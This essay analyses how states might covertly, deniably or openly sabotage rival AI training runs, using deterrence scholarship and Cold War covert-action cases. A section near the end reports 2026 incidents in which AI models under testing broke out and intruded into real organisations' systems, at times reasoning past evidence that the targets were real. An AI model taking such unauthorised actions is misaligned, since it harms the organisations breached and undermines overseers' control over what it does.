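# Covert, Deniable and Acknowledged Attacks on AI Programs: Secrecy as a Way to Control Escalation

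## Why states might attack AI programs, and how visibly

A government that wants to stop or slow a rival's work on artificial intelligence (AI) can attack it secretly, deniably or openly. Secret and deniable attacks are both covert operations, meaning actions abroad whose sponsor tries to stay hidden or at least unacknowledged. An open attack is acknowledged force if the government publicly takes responsibility for it. Governments have faced the same choice over nuclear programs, coups and proxy wars, and scholars of those cases have long asked whether secrecy keeps a conflict small. In 2025 and 2026 several writers took up the question of attacks on AI programs.

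### What there is to attack

Discussions of attacks on AI programs usually assume that the target is a frontier training run, which produces one of the most capable AI systems of its day. Developers pass enormous amounts of text, images and other data through a neural network, a mathematical structure with many billions of adjustable numbers. After each batch of data, software adjusts those numbers to improve the network's outputs slightly, and a run repeats this for weeks or months. The final numbers, called weights, are stored in a file that the owner can copy and use elsewhere. Once copies exist, destroying the building where the run took place no longer destroys the model, so an attacker who wants to stop a particular system has a reason to act before then.

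Training on this scale takes a lot of computing power. A July 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tied AI breakthroughs to amassing specialised chips in massive data centres. The chips sit close together because they constantly exchange results during a training run, and distance slows the exchange. They also need more electricity and cooling than most sites can supply. A program with thousands of staff may therefore depend on a handful of buildings for some months.

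Buildings like that are hard to hide. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, judge that rivals can probably see and sabotage AI projects fairly well as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. (Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival.) They add that this could change if developers learned to train strong models on far fewer chips or across many scattered sites, which would leave rivals less to watch and attack.

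A state might attack a rival's AI program because it fears what the program could produce. Many developers aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches human performance across a wide variety of tasks, and some aim for superintelligence, which would far exceed it. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former national security staffer in the Obama administration, lists five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China. It could speed up economic growth, give its owner influence over the world's information, produce new military capabilities, escape its makers' control on a large scale, or upset politics at home and abroad. A rival therefore has at least two reasons to be afraid. The winner might use its advantage against the loser, in the extreme case threatening the loser's survival as a state, or it might lose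 control of the system, in which case the damage would spread beyond its own borders.

Stokes himself doubts that AGI would automatically lead to dominance. Its owner would have to find valuable tasks that it does more cheaply than the alternatives, and in some areas that might not work. But a government considering an attack has to decide before anyone knows whether AGI would bring dominance, because the training run may finish while its leaders wait for proof.

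### Escalation, deterrence and preventive attack

Escalation is a rise in the scale, scope or violence of a conflict. An escalation ladder ranks hostile actions from least to most severe, which helps strategists think about how a conflict might move from one kind of action to another. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act, either by threatening harm that would outweigh the gain or by making it clear that the attempt would fail.

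A state launches a preventive attack because it expects to be weaker in the future and wants to stop a rival from gaining an advantage, or to keep one it already holds. This differs from a pre-emptive attack, which a state launches because it believes an enemy is about to strike. A rising rival may promise to behave well, but both sides know that nothing will bind it to that promise once it is stronger. Scholars of war call this a commitment problem. Sabotaging a training run is preventive because a half-trained model does not yet threaten anyone.

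### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang combined these ideas in a proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They call the proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear power could attack without being destroyed in return. The threatened penalty under MAIM is much smaller, since the offender stands to lose its AI project rather than its cities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also think that AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that the AI superpowers already live under something like MAIM.

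Their ladder has five rungs. The lowest is espionage, in which intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building without damaging it. Next is covert sabotage, which slows a project or makes its results worse. The victim may not know who did it, or even that there was an attack. The third rung is an overt cyberattack, which disrupts a data centre or the services it relies on in an obviously deliberate way. The fourth is physical strikes on data centres, and the fifth is wider hostilities, in which the two states threaten or attack targets unrelated to AI.

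Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's ladder in effect ranks attacks both by the damage they do and by how plainly the victim and its public can see that someone attacked. It places covert sabotage a rung below an overt cyberattack, even though a hidden operation that spoils six months of training could set a developer back far more than an open cyberattack that shuts a site for two days. This order may well be correct if governments respond more to what everyone can see than to what they have lost, but that is an assumption about how governments behave, and the ranking of the lower rungs depends on it.

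Critics mainly challenge MAIM as deterrence. The RAND-affiliated essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, for instance, disputes that the threat is credible and finds no obvious threshold for carrying it out. Barnett and Scher worry more about whether such a world would be stable. They describe a "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, close to MAIM, in which countries keep AI progress slow by interfering with each other's projects or threatening to. Security at the main projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing the technology, but weak enough to let rival governments monitor and sabotage the work. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high, the same as for an all-out American national race to superintelligence and above their "mid" rating for a world with little government involvement. These ratings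 are their own judgements, not the results of a model or data. Still, their concern about this way of slowing AI carries some weight because they favour slowing it down more than almost anyone.

### A live question in 2026

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper from RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, models the race between the United States and China as a game. When each side chooses only once, the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage, meaning that neither player does better by holding back, whatever the other does. When Root adds dangers that build up over time for both players, such as misuse or loss of control, conditions for cooperation can appear. The first result is easy to over-read because a single-round game leaves out the victim's reply, which is exactly what a government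 would worry about before attacking.

In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The war was not about AI, but the attacks showed that a state would treat data centres as military targets.

In a report published on 27 August 2026, Stokes assumes, without predicting it, that AGI exists or is imminent. He works through four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. One recommendation CNAS published is that US policymakers use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how they might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI. Others are to open diplomatic channels with China about AI and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first.

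RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a precedent for this sort of exercise, a game called Two Moonshots that was run six times. Participants advise the US president. They learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months, and they have to recommend a response. Stokes wants the government to ask a narrower and harder question about intervention itself.

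Stokes's options range from diplomacy and espionage to cyber operations and military force, and he considers some riskier than others. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes his passage on sabotage. A state that has fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's AGI systems by physical infiltration or by cyberattack, and, Stokes writes, "Cyberattacks to sabotage AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The French technology site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, reports that he calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war. The same intuition underlies the MAIM ladder, but here it appears in advice to a government. Stokes says only that cyberattacks "might" not provoke large-scale retaliation,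 and a cyberattack is not necessarily secret, because the victim may trace it within days or the attacker may want the victim to know. If cyber sabotage does provoke less retaliation, the reason could be that it is hidden, that it kills nobody, or that states have grown used to it.

The press was more interested in military strikes. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) is typical of the headlines, although the report's summary recommends an exercise and does not mention strikes. The reception in China was hostile. *"Reckless in the Extreme": US Think Tank Proposes "Military Strikes" on Chinese Data Centres* (2026), published by the Shanghai news site Guancha on 4 September, accused Stokes of using a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure, and of pushing technological competition to the edge of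 a hot war. Guancha took the charge of recklessness from an American, William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, who warned of war between two nuclear powers. Guancha conceded that a think-tank report is not US policy, but complained that open talk of this kind poisons the atmosphere. It objected to the talk of espionage as well as bombing.

Hu Xijin, a former chief editor of a Chinese state newspaper, wrote that if the United States attacked Chinese data centres by military means, China's retaliation would not stay in the Asia-Pacific and its missiles would hit the American mainland. The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN reported the threat in *Washington Think Tank Urges White House to "Consider Military Strike on One Place in China"* (2026). Hu holds no office, and a commentator's threat is poor evidence of what Beijing would do, but it is an example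 of the demands that Chinese leaders would hear after a visible military strike. If a training run failed for no known reason, commentators would have no attack to respond to.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

The most careful case for doubting that governments will come to this choice is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). It sets aside whether AGI is near and examines what would follow politically if progress continued. It works through three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting one. On this view, a leader with a rival close behind is more likely to attack than a laggard trying to stop the leader, which is the case Stokes discusses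 in his passage on sabotage.

RAND published a version of the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, and Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes its framework at some length. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.) Four things decide how strong the temptation is:

1. the kind of shift in the balance of power that leaders expect, including its size and speed;
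2. how well the various preventive strategies would work;
3. what those strategies would cost;
4. how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems, counting a future in which the rival, once stronger, makes extortionate demands.

States are most likely to attack AI programs when their leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect these to come fast and to last for whoever is first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, as most technologies have, a government that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to fight. Clark therefore concludes that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could itself make an attack more likely.

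Burdette and three other RAND researchers reached a similar verdict in an article that RAND summarised in its November 2025 newsletter. They count preventive war among six ways AI could lead to conflict, and think none of the six is likely to set off a major war directly, because leaders usually manage crises rather than escalate them and because nuclear weapons discourage aggression. Their apparent disagreement with Barnett and Scher comes partly from a difference in the questions asked. Barnett and Scher rate the danger in a world where states already hold back each other's AI by sabotage, while Burdette and Demelash ask whether anyone would start a war over AI in the first place. They also differ in substance, since Barnett and Scher expect AI to overturn the balance of power, while Burdette and his colleagues expect the old restraints to keep working.

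Some of the sceptics' remedies would make an attack less rewarding. Burdette and Demelash suggest dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that no program depends on a few vulnerable sites. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AGI takes. Their strategy, which is not a plan for winning or slowing the race, is to make the US AI industry more resilient and build up defences against AI-enabled weapons.

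A low probability of war does not imply a low probability of sabotage, however. Burdette and Demelash write that leaders who feared being left at the mercy of a mortal enemy might gamble on force if they believed they could avoid a general war. Secrecy could give them that belief, and the political scientist Austin Carson has argued that it can be well founded, because hidden action spares both governments the public pressure to retaliate. If so, a covert attack on an AI program is less likely to start a war than an open one, and therefore more tempting. It may also do less damage, fail to deter anyone, and look worse once discovered.

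## Undetected, deniable, unacknowledged and acknowledged attacks

The claim that secrecy keeps a conflict small is hard to test when "covert" can mean several things. It may mean that nobody has noticed an attack, that nobody can tell who did it, or only that the government responsible won't admit it. An attack often fits one of these meanings but not the others. Anyone in Crimea in early 2014 could see the soldiers taking over the peninsula, and most people could guess where they came from, but Moscow denied having sent them.

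Attacks differ in whether anyone has noticed them, whether the sponsor is known, and whether the sponsor has admitted responsibility. Only four of the eight possible combinations make much sense, because nobody can identify the sponsor of an attack they haven't noticed, and an admission normally reveals both the attack and its sponsor. False claims of responsibility are an exception.

| Type of attack | Has anyone noticed it? | Do they know the sponsor? | Has the sponsor admitted it? | Historical example | Hypothetical AI example |
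|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected | No | No | No | The SolarWinds computer intrusion, before anyone found it | A model turns out weaker than planned and its developers blame their own data |
| Deniable | Yes | No | No | The 2022 explosions on the Nord Stream gas pipelines, early in the investigation | Engineers find that someone tampered with a training run, but can't tell a rival state from a criminal or a disgruntled employee |
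| Unacknowledged | Yes | Yes | No | Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 | Officials tell reporters which state damaged a data centre, and that state denies it |
| Acknowledged | Yes | Yes | Yes | Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 | A government bombs a data centre and announces it the next day |

The SolarWinds operation was espionage rather than sabotage, but it shows how long a skilled intruder can go unnoticed. De Buchet's essay on Russian covert action, *Crisis of Secrecy* (2025), cites it as a sophisticated operation that took months to detect.

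The table describes what people know at a particular time, while "covert" and "clandestine" describe what the sponsor intends. In a clandestine operation, the sponsor intends to hide that the operation happened at all. If the target discovers the damage after a month and the culprit after a year, the attack goes from undetected to deniable to unacknowledged, even though the sponsor's intention never changed.

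### Known to whom?

The answers also depend on whose knowledge we mean. The target's leaders may know things that its public doesn't, and so may the attacker's citizens and allies, or uninvolved states. In *Grey is the new black*, the intelligence historians Cormac and Aldrich (2018) describe several operations in which these audiences knew different things.

In the mid-1960s Britain fought a secret war against Egyptian interests in Yemen. President Nasser of Egypt knew enough about it to send the people running it a Christmas card. Around the same time, British special forces raided Indonesian territory, partly as a warning. The warning didn't have the intended effect because the Indonesian army's internal communications were so poor. The soldiers under attack noticed the raids, but that did not ensure that anyone who could change policy understood what they were for.

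Sometimes the attacker wants its own public to know what it is doing. In the 1980s, Ronald Reagan hinted publicly that the United States was helping the Afghan resistance against the Soviet army. Lord Carrington, then British foreign secretary, refused to deny that Britain was also sending arms, because a denial would have taken pressure off Moscow and exposed his government to criticism at home for not acting on its words. Britain therefore hinted at more covert action than it was carrying out.

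Historians working in former Soviet bloc archives have found that Soviet intelligence knew about many Western operations that were supposed to be secret. Secrecy kept those operations out of official public business, but it can't have kept the adversary ignorant. Tacit collusion requires this situation, because it involves rivals keeping the same secret without any agreement, since each gains from silence. Such a fact is an open secret when the governments concerned, and often the press, know it but none of those governments officially admits it.

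An attack on an AI program would probably involve at least one more audience. A private company's engineers could find the damage before any government heard of it. If the data centre were in a third country, that country's government might find out before the company's home government.

### Plausible deniability as doctrine

Plausible deniability means that the sponsor can deny responsibility and be believed. The phrase goes back to NSC 10/2, a US National Security Council directive of June 1948. It defined covert operations by two conditions: American responsibility had to be "not evident to unauthorized persons", and the government had to be able to "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" if someone uncovered the operation. Neither condition requires the act itself to stay hidden, so an explosion could satisfy both as long as nobody could show who had set it off.

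According to the Office of the Historian's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs*, a US State Department history, the directive covered propaganda, economic warfare, support for resistance movements and "preventive direct action, including sabotage". It excluded espionage and armed conflict by recognised military forces. By this standard, the covert sabotage on the MAIM ladder clearly counts as a covert operation, but a missile strike on a data centre by a country's air force does not, even if the government refuses to discuss it.

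Later American documents kept the idea but made it less precise. Reagan's Executive Order 12333 of 1981 described operations in which the government's role "is not apparent or acknowledged publicly". Cormac and Aldrich object that this conflates two things, because a role can be apparent without anyone acknowledging it.

A British government committee had already drawn this distinction in 1964. It called an operation untraceable if Britain's role "at best will not even be suspected and at worst cannot be proved". It called an operation deniable if ministers judged it politically feasible to deny complicity in Parliament or at the United Nations, even though Britain had probably connived in it and there was arguable evidence of official involvement. So a British official of the time could call an operation deniable without expecting anyone to believe the denial. This is now called implausible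 deniability, in which the sponsor is widely known but does not admit responsibility.

### Was deniability ever plausible?

Cormac and Aldrich argue that plausible deniability was often a fiction, even in the early Cold War. A book published in 1953 described the CIA's covert program in Europe, including its failures. Their best-known case is the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 some 1,400 Cuban exiles, whom the CIA had trained and armed, landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, and his forces defeated them within three days. American newspapers had already reported on the training camps in Florida and Guatemala, yet President Kennedy cancelled air strikes in support of the landing, partly because they would have made the American role too obvious.

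Kennedy took public responsibility within days, which turned an unacknowledged attack into an acknowledged one. To his astonishment, his approval rating rose to 82 per cent. Cormac and Aldrich take this as evidence that exposure can benefit a leader at home, though they accept that the operation plainly failed. They argue that governments kept using covert action, even when they could expect someone to see through it, because an operation that everyone recognises but nobody admits still has uses. It lets leaders show resolve to an adversary without an open confrontation, and look tough at home while avoiding formal accountability. Cormac and Aldrich would therefore define covert action as intervention that the sponsor does not acknowledge, rather than by plausible deniability.

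This is convincing for large paramilitary operations. Some of the Cold War's "secret armies" had as many as 40,000 people, and no government can hide that for long. It is less clear how far the finding applies to sabotage of computer systems, which might take far fewer people and leave nothing visible to passers-by. The record is also skewed, since historians can't study operations that never came to light. Cormac and Aldrich acknowledge this, and it means they can claim that many successful operations were not secret, but not that few operations are secret.

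Their definition also makes retaliation harder to predict, because it puts an attack that the victim never discovered in the same category as one that was in the news for a month. The sponsor acknowledged neither, but only the second can put a government under pressure to respond.

### Protecting the state or protecting the leader

The political scientist Michael Poznansky distinguishes two models of deniability. In the state model, a government denies that its country was involved at all. In the executive model, the country's role may be clear, but the president or prime minister can deny having known about it.

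A government hides the state's role (the state model) mainly because of other countries, and the target, a journalist or an ally might expose it. A leader hides a personal role (the executive model) mainly because of domestic politics. The leader's role is easier to keep secret because only a few people inside the government know who approved what. Poznansky thinks the state model is compatible with democratic norms and the executive model conflicts with them. Denying that the leader knew is meant to stop the country's own overseers from holding the leader to account, while a denial aimed at foreigners need not have that effect.

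The Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s is an example of the executive model. Officials in Reagan's administration secretly sold weapons to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, testified that he had deliberately not told Reagan that the money was going to the rebels, so that Reagan could deny knowing. Congress had by then tried to prevent this kind of denial by requiring the president to report covert actions through a formal "finding". An American operation against a foreign AI program would also need a finding, so a president who followed the law could still deny the operation to Beijing but could not claim ignorance of it within the US government.

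The difference affects how the target can respond. If the attacking state denies everything, the target has to accept or reject the denial. If the attacker's leader blames a subordinate, the target can demand that someone be punished, and may be able to treat the matter as closed even if it suspects the leader knew.

### Russia in Ukraine, 2014

Russia's conduct in 2014 is the standard modern example of implausible deniability. Soldiers without insignia, soon nicknamed "little green men", took control of Crimea in February and March. Vladimir Putin said they were local self-defence units but, as De Buchet notes, admitted a year later that they were Russian. Even the date of the decision is unclear. Duffield (2024) points out in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action* that Putin gave the order on 22 February, but the Russian medal for the operation gives 20 February as its start.

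The fighting then spread to eastern Ukraine, where Russian intelligence officers and special forces supplied and advised a mixture of irregulars and mercenaries. Moscow denied any involvement, while people posted smartphone photographs of Russian troops online. Cormac and Aldrich observe that Western news organisations still reported the denials respectfully, because their conventions called for presenting both sides. The denials were useful even if nobody believed them, because they gave governments that were reluctant to act something to argue about and slowed decisions in NATO, a cumbersome alliance.

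De Buchet goes further and credits the denial over Crimea with preventing a military confrontation with NATO. That is hard to establish. Ukraine was not a member, so NATO had no duty to defend it, and Western governments had shown little willingness to fight Russia over it. There might have been no confrontation even if Putin had told the truth from the start.

Duffield draws the most radical conclusion from Crimea, arguing that governments can carry out severe covert actions only after they have built up a public story about a threat, and that an action is worth doing only if it feeds that story. Complete secrecy is therefore a disadvantage in his view. That may hold for operations meant to impress or frighten, but it does not hold for an attack meant to delay a rival, which can set a training run back six months without anybody knowing why.

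### Hired criminals, leaks and apparent accidents

**Hired criminals.** Investigators may identify who carried out an attack without knowing who sponsored it. RUSI's *Covert Wars, Criminal Gangs, and the 'New Threat' Environment* (2025), by Robert Schuett and Luca Trenta, describes a plot to kill an Iranian dissident and a companion for $350,000. US prosecutors tied it to Iran's intelligence ministry and in January 2024 charged an Iranian drug smuggler and two Canadians, one of them a member of the Hells Angels. Schuett and Trenta think such arrangements restore a "veneer of plausible deniability", since a state can split an operation into small jobs for people who may not know who they are working for. De Buchet concludes that Russia's use of hired amateurs for sabotage in Europe has widened the campaign but made it less deniable.

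Both can be right, because investigators can learn little from one arson attack by a petty criminal, but dozens of similar attacks on countries that support Ukraine suggest a common sponsor. A state that hired criminals to damage one data centre would therefore be harder to identify than one that did it ten times. In either case, the attacks stay deniable, as the table defines it, until someone can connect the criminals to the government.

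Suppose unnamed officials boast to a newspaper that their country wrecked a rival's training run. The sponsor is now known, or at least widely believed to be known, but nobody has admitted anything on the record. American officials did something similar with CIA drone strikes in Yemen. They planted stories, probably with White House approval, that kept the American public minimally informed and mentioned Yemen's consent without formally acknowledging it.

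In practice, an attack is best treated as acknowledged only when someone entitled to speak for the state has publicly accepted responsibility for it. A leak therefore leaves an attack unacknowledged, and the government can still dismiss the leak as an official's boast. But the target's public may find an anonymous boast as insulting as an official announcement, so the legal category is a poor guide to how much anger to expect. Leaks can also be false, as Britain's hints about Afghanistan partly were.

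Large computing projects often break down for ordinary reasons. If a cooling system fails during a training run, the operator knows about the damage but not whether an attack caused it. A saboteur can therefore succeed by hiding only the cause, even if the damage is noticed.

Investigators can also see an attack where there was none. Duffield suggests looking for hidden operations by asking whose story an event would serve. He lists a 25 per cent fall in Ukrainian fertiliser production as a possible sign of Russian economic sabotage, but warns that such events may be coincidences and need corroboration. In a race between two AI powers, this method would be nearly useless because almost any failure on one side benefits the other.

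### AI models that break in without orders

In 2026 several AI developers found that models they were testing had broken into real organisations' systems. These cases raise the question of whether anyone intended the attack, whereas older writing on covert action could mostly assume that someone did.

The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models and data. On 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into some of its internal systems. It had more than 17,000 recorded events to study and had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know which model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models had done it. OpenAI's technical report describes the intrusion as an unintended result of the models trying to solve a cybersecurity test. According to The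 Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive strongly believed that there was "no malicious intent". The two companies' accounts of how the models got in differed in important ways.

Citing Reuters, Saunders writes in the newsletter *AIPolitics 25* that at least a week passed between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI's realisation that it was responsible. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI made the connection only after Hugging Face went public. Asking whether a sponsor admits an attack assumes that the sponsor knows about it, and during that time OpenAI could have denied involvement sincerely but wrongly.

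Neither side noticed some other intrusions. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 test runs found that its Claude models had entered three organisations' systems, in one case as early as April. The two organisations Anthropic could contact had not detected anything. The first review missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September.

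Governments have been involved too. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A foreign victim that traced such activity to its origin would have found a British state agency. *The Myth of the "Rogue" AI* (Nightfire, 2026), a pseudonymous and openly hostile newsletter, alleges that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health-statistics site in June and that the government learned of it only on 10 September.

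A state that attacks a rival's AI program could now claim that a company's model had escaped from a test. Unlike in a classic denial, the state would admit where the attack came from and deny only that anyone intended it. This is closer to Poznansky's executive model, with the AI in place of the subordinate who exceeded his orders. The state might also be able to blame a contractor. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that when one of Meta's models got internet access during testing, Meta attributed it to a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing company.

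A rival government might not believe that an attack was the work of a model that had broken out of its test environment. Hugging Face accepted OpenAI's explanation at once, but OpenAI had come forward by itself, and both companies had strong reasons to cooperate. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes a model's breaking out of its test environment from its breaking into someone else's system. The victim can examine only the break-in, because evidence of the breakout is in the developer's logs, which a government would be reluctant to show to a rival. Even complete logs may not show whether the explanation is true. Anthropic said in July that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. In September it said that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs, having found that their reasoning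 was biased towards ignoring evidence that the systems were real.

The excuse would also be much more plausible for some attacks than for others. Anthropic found that its models only ever tried to solve the exercises they had been given and never tried to conceal what they had done. A clumsy intrusion in which someone copied files would fit that pattern, but weeks of carefully interfering with a rival's training run and removing the traces would not.

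Victims could misjudge whether an intrusion was deliberate. A Chinese laboratory might correctly trace an accidental intrusion to an American developer's servers but wrongly conclude that Washington had ordered it. After enough such accidents, its security staff might also dismiss real sabotage as another stray test.

An attack can also fall between an accident and an order. An article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, warns of escalation if governments lose control of AI agents that they have sent against real targets. A government would then have ordered an attack, but not the one that took place. Its leaders could truthfully say that they never approved the damage, but the target would have little reason to believe them, since they had sent the agent to attack someone.

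## The argument that secrecy limits escalation

Governments usually hide an attack so that the victim won't see it coming or find out who was behind it. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson studied a different kind of secrecy, in which a government hides its part in a war from almost everyone except its main rival. His cases are covert interventions, in which an outside power secretly sends military help, including some personnel, to one side of a war in another country. Other major powers nearly always notice these interventions. Carson asked why a government would hide something its rival was going to see anyway, and why the rival so often helped to hide it.

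His answer is that both governments are afraid of a bigger war. The argument has five premises:

1. Both governments want to keep the conflict limited. Since the First World War, open fighting between major powers has been so destructive that leaders try to avoid it even while they compete hard over a local war.
2. Public knowledge strengthens hawks, the people who favour a forceful response. Once voters, legislators and newspapers know that a rival's soldiers are killing their own, a leader who holds back looks weak. Carson thinks dictators face this pressure too.
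3. Secrecy removes that pressure. If only a few officials know about an intervention, they can respond mildly, or do nothing, without paying for it at home.
4. Staying covert tells the rival that the intervener's aims are limited.
5. A rival that detects the intervention may therefore gain by keeping quiet. Going public would stir up hawks, and it would suggest that the rival did not care about keeping the war small.

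Abram Shulsky (2019), reviewing *Secret Wars* for the Naval War College, explains that secrecy is a believable sign of restraint because it puts the intervener at a disadvantage. A covert intervener may have to send a smaller force with less powerful weapons, its supply lines are more awkward, and it gives up the prestige of openly supporting an ally. A government that accepts these disadvantages gives up some of its chance of winning in order to keep the war small, but it doesn't look weak, because it is still fighting. Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, quotes Carson's phrase for this combination, "moderate resolve and moderate restraint".

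This shared silence is tacit collusion. The government that has detected the intervention keeps its evidence private, and denies or ignores the story if a journalist gets hold of it. In an earlier article, *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), Carson argues that tacit collusion arises when both sides want to manage the risk of escalation but neither will give in. He borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to theatre. In Carson's version, the rivals are actors who perform a limited war for the public and can see each other break its rules backstage.

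Carson thinks that a sponsor's refusal to admit an intervention reassures the rival even after the press has exposed it, because the refusal shows that the sponsor still wants to keep the war limited.

### The air war over Korea

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and by the autumn an American-led United Nations force had pushed it back almost to the Chinese border. On 1 November, Soviet pilots in swept-wing jets surprised UN aircrews over the Yalu, the river that marks the border. The US Air Force's official history was still suggesting in 1983 that the jets' pilots were Chinese, according to a Washington Times (2003) review of Xiaoming Zhang's history of the air war.

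An estimated 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel served in air combat and anti-aircraft roles in the Korean War, according to John Schuessler in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020), a set of reviews by political scientists with a reply from Carson. They took part in every major air battle from late 1950 to the spring of 1953, so the airmen of two nuclear powers were killing each other for more than two years. The main Soviet unit, the 64th Fighter Aviation Corps (1953), reported that it had shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft and lost 110 pilots and 319 planes. The number of victories is almost certainly inflated, since the corps claimed about 65 B-29 bombers, while the Korean War Educator, a website about the war, counts 16 lost to enemy fighters.

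Moscow tried hard to hide its pilots in the Korean War. Their planes carried North Korean or Chinese markings, and the pilots were ordered to speak only Korean phrases over the radio, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Soviet Pilots over MiG Alley*. Carson says they had to memorise Chinese words. Preble (2019), in *Covert Wars, To What End?*, repeats a Soviet veteran's recollection that this worked until the first real fight, when the pilots forgot everything but their swear words. Stalin also forbade them to fly behind enemy lines, where the UN could capture anyone who came down. At first the corps stayed behind the Yalu and the coastline, and later it covered North Korea to a depth of up to 75 kilometres. The Soviet public heard only that the dead had been on a "special mission".

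American intelligence detected the disguised Soviet pilots within months. The CIA's *Russian pilots identified in Korean War*, an item in its daily report for 30 March 1951, described urgent radio traffic "in excellent Russian" between fighter pilots and ground controllers. Analysts had suspected for some time that Russians were flying, and called the intercepts the first acceptable evidence. In July 1952 the CIA's *Analysis reveals Soviet pilots engaged in 75 percent of Korean air combat* reported that Soviet pilots had flown at least three-quarters of the MiG-15s that fought over North Korea between March and May. Chinese pilots had flown 10 per cent, and analysts could not identify who flew the rest. That month a US intelligence estimate, *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea*, concluded that "a de facto air war" existed between the UN and the Soviet Union.

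Washington kept this secret. An American reporter confirmed in 1951 that Soviet pilots were fighting, and a general admitted it, but both governments kept denying it. The Korean War Educator quotes an explanation from Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's policy planning at the time. If the government disclosed the facts, he said, "the American public would demand retaliation", and officials did not want a war with the Soviets. His colleague John Davies expected Moscow to have the same worry, and wrote that the Kremlin must know it was playing with "the volatile fire of American democracy".

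Some of these secrets lasted into this century. In November 1952 a US Navy pilot, Royce Williams, fought seven Soviet MiG-15s that had flown from Vladivostok. The U.S. Navy (2026) records that the fight stayed classified for more than 50 years and that Williams received the Medal of Honor for it on 24 February 2026. *The Russians in MiG Alley* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1991) reported that Soviet veterans had begun to talk in 1989.

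Korea fits Carson's argument well, but secrecy was not the only thing limiting the war. The July 1952 estimate judged that Moscow almost certainly thought it could send more aircraft to North Korea and Manchuria "under methods presently employed" without serious risk of a wider war, but would see a grave risk of global war in sending Soviet pilots over UN-held territory. American analysts were therefore watching where the planes flew as well as whether Moscow admitted to them. The effects of location and secrecy are hard to separate because Soviet pilots stayed out of UN-held territory partly to keep their involvement secret. It is doubtful that Washington would have stayed quiet if they had bombed Seoul in unmarked planes.

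### Sixteen interventions in four wars

Carson tested the theory on 16 interventions in four wars: the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. He used archives and declassified intelligence to check what each government did and whether its leaders acted for the reasons he proposes. Schuessler reports that the theory was right about both outcome and process in 12 of the 16 cases.

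Other scholars had mainly explained wartime secrecy in two ways. One is operational security, in which armies hide things from the enemy to gain an advantage, as China did when it secretly moved troops into Korea. The other is that leaders hide a war from a public that would oppose it, and Carson's example is the American intervention in Vietnam. He accepts that both happen, but argues that neither explains tacit collusion. If the Soviet Union gained a military advantage from hiding its pilots, the United States should have exposed them to cancel it. If the Soviet Union was hiding them from a public that would have objected, the United States had a strong reason to tell that public. Neither explains why a government would keep denying an operation after newspapers had described it.

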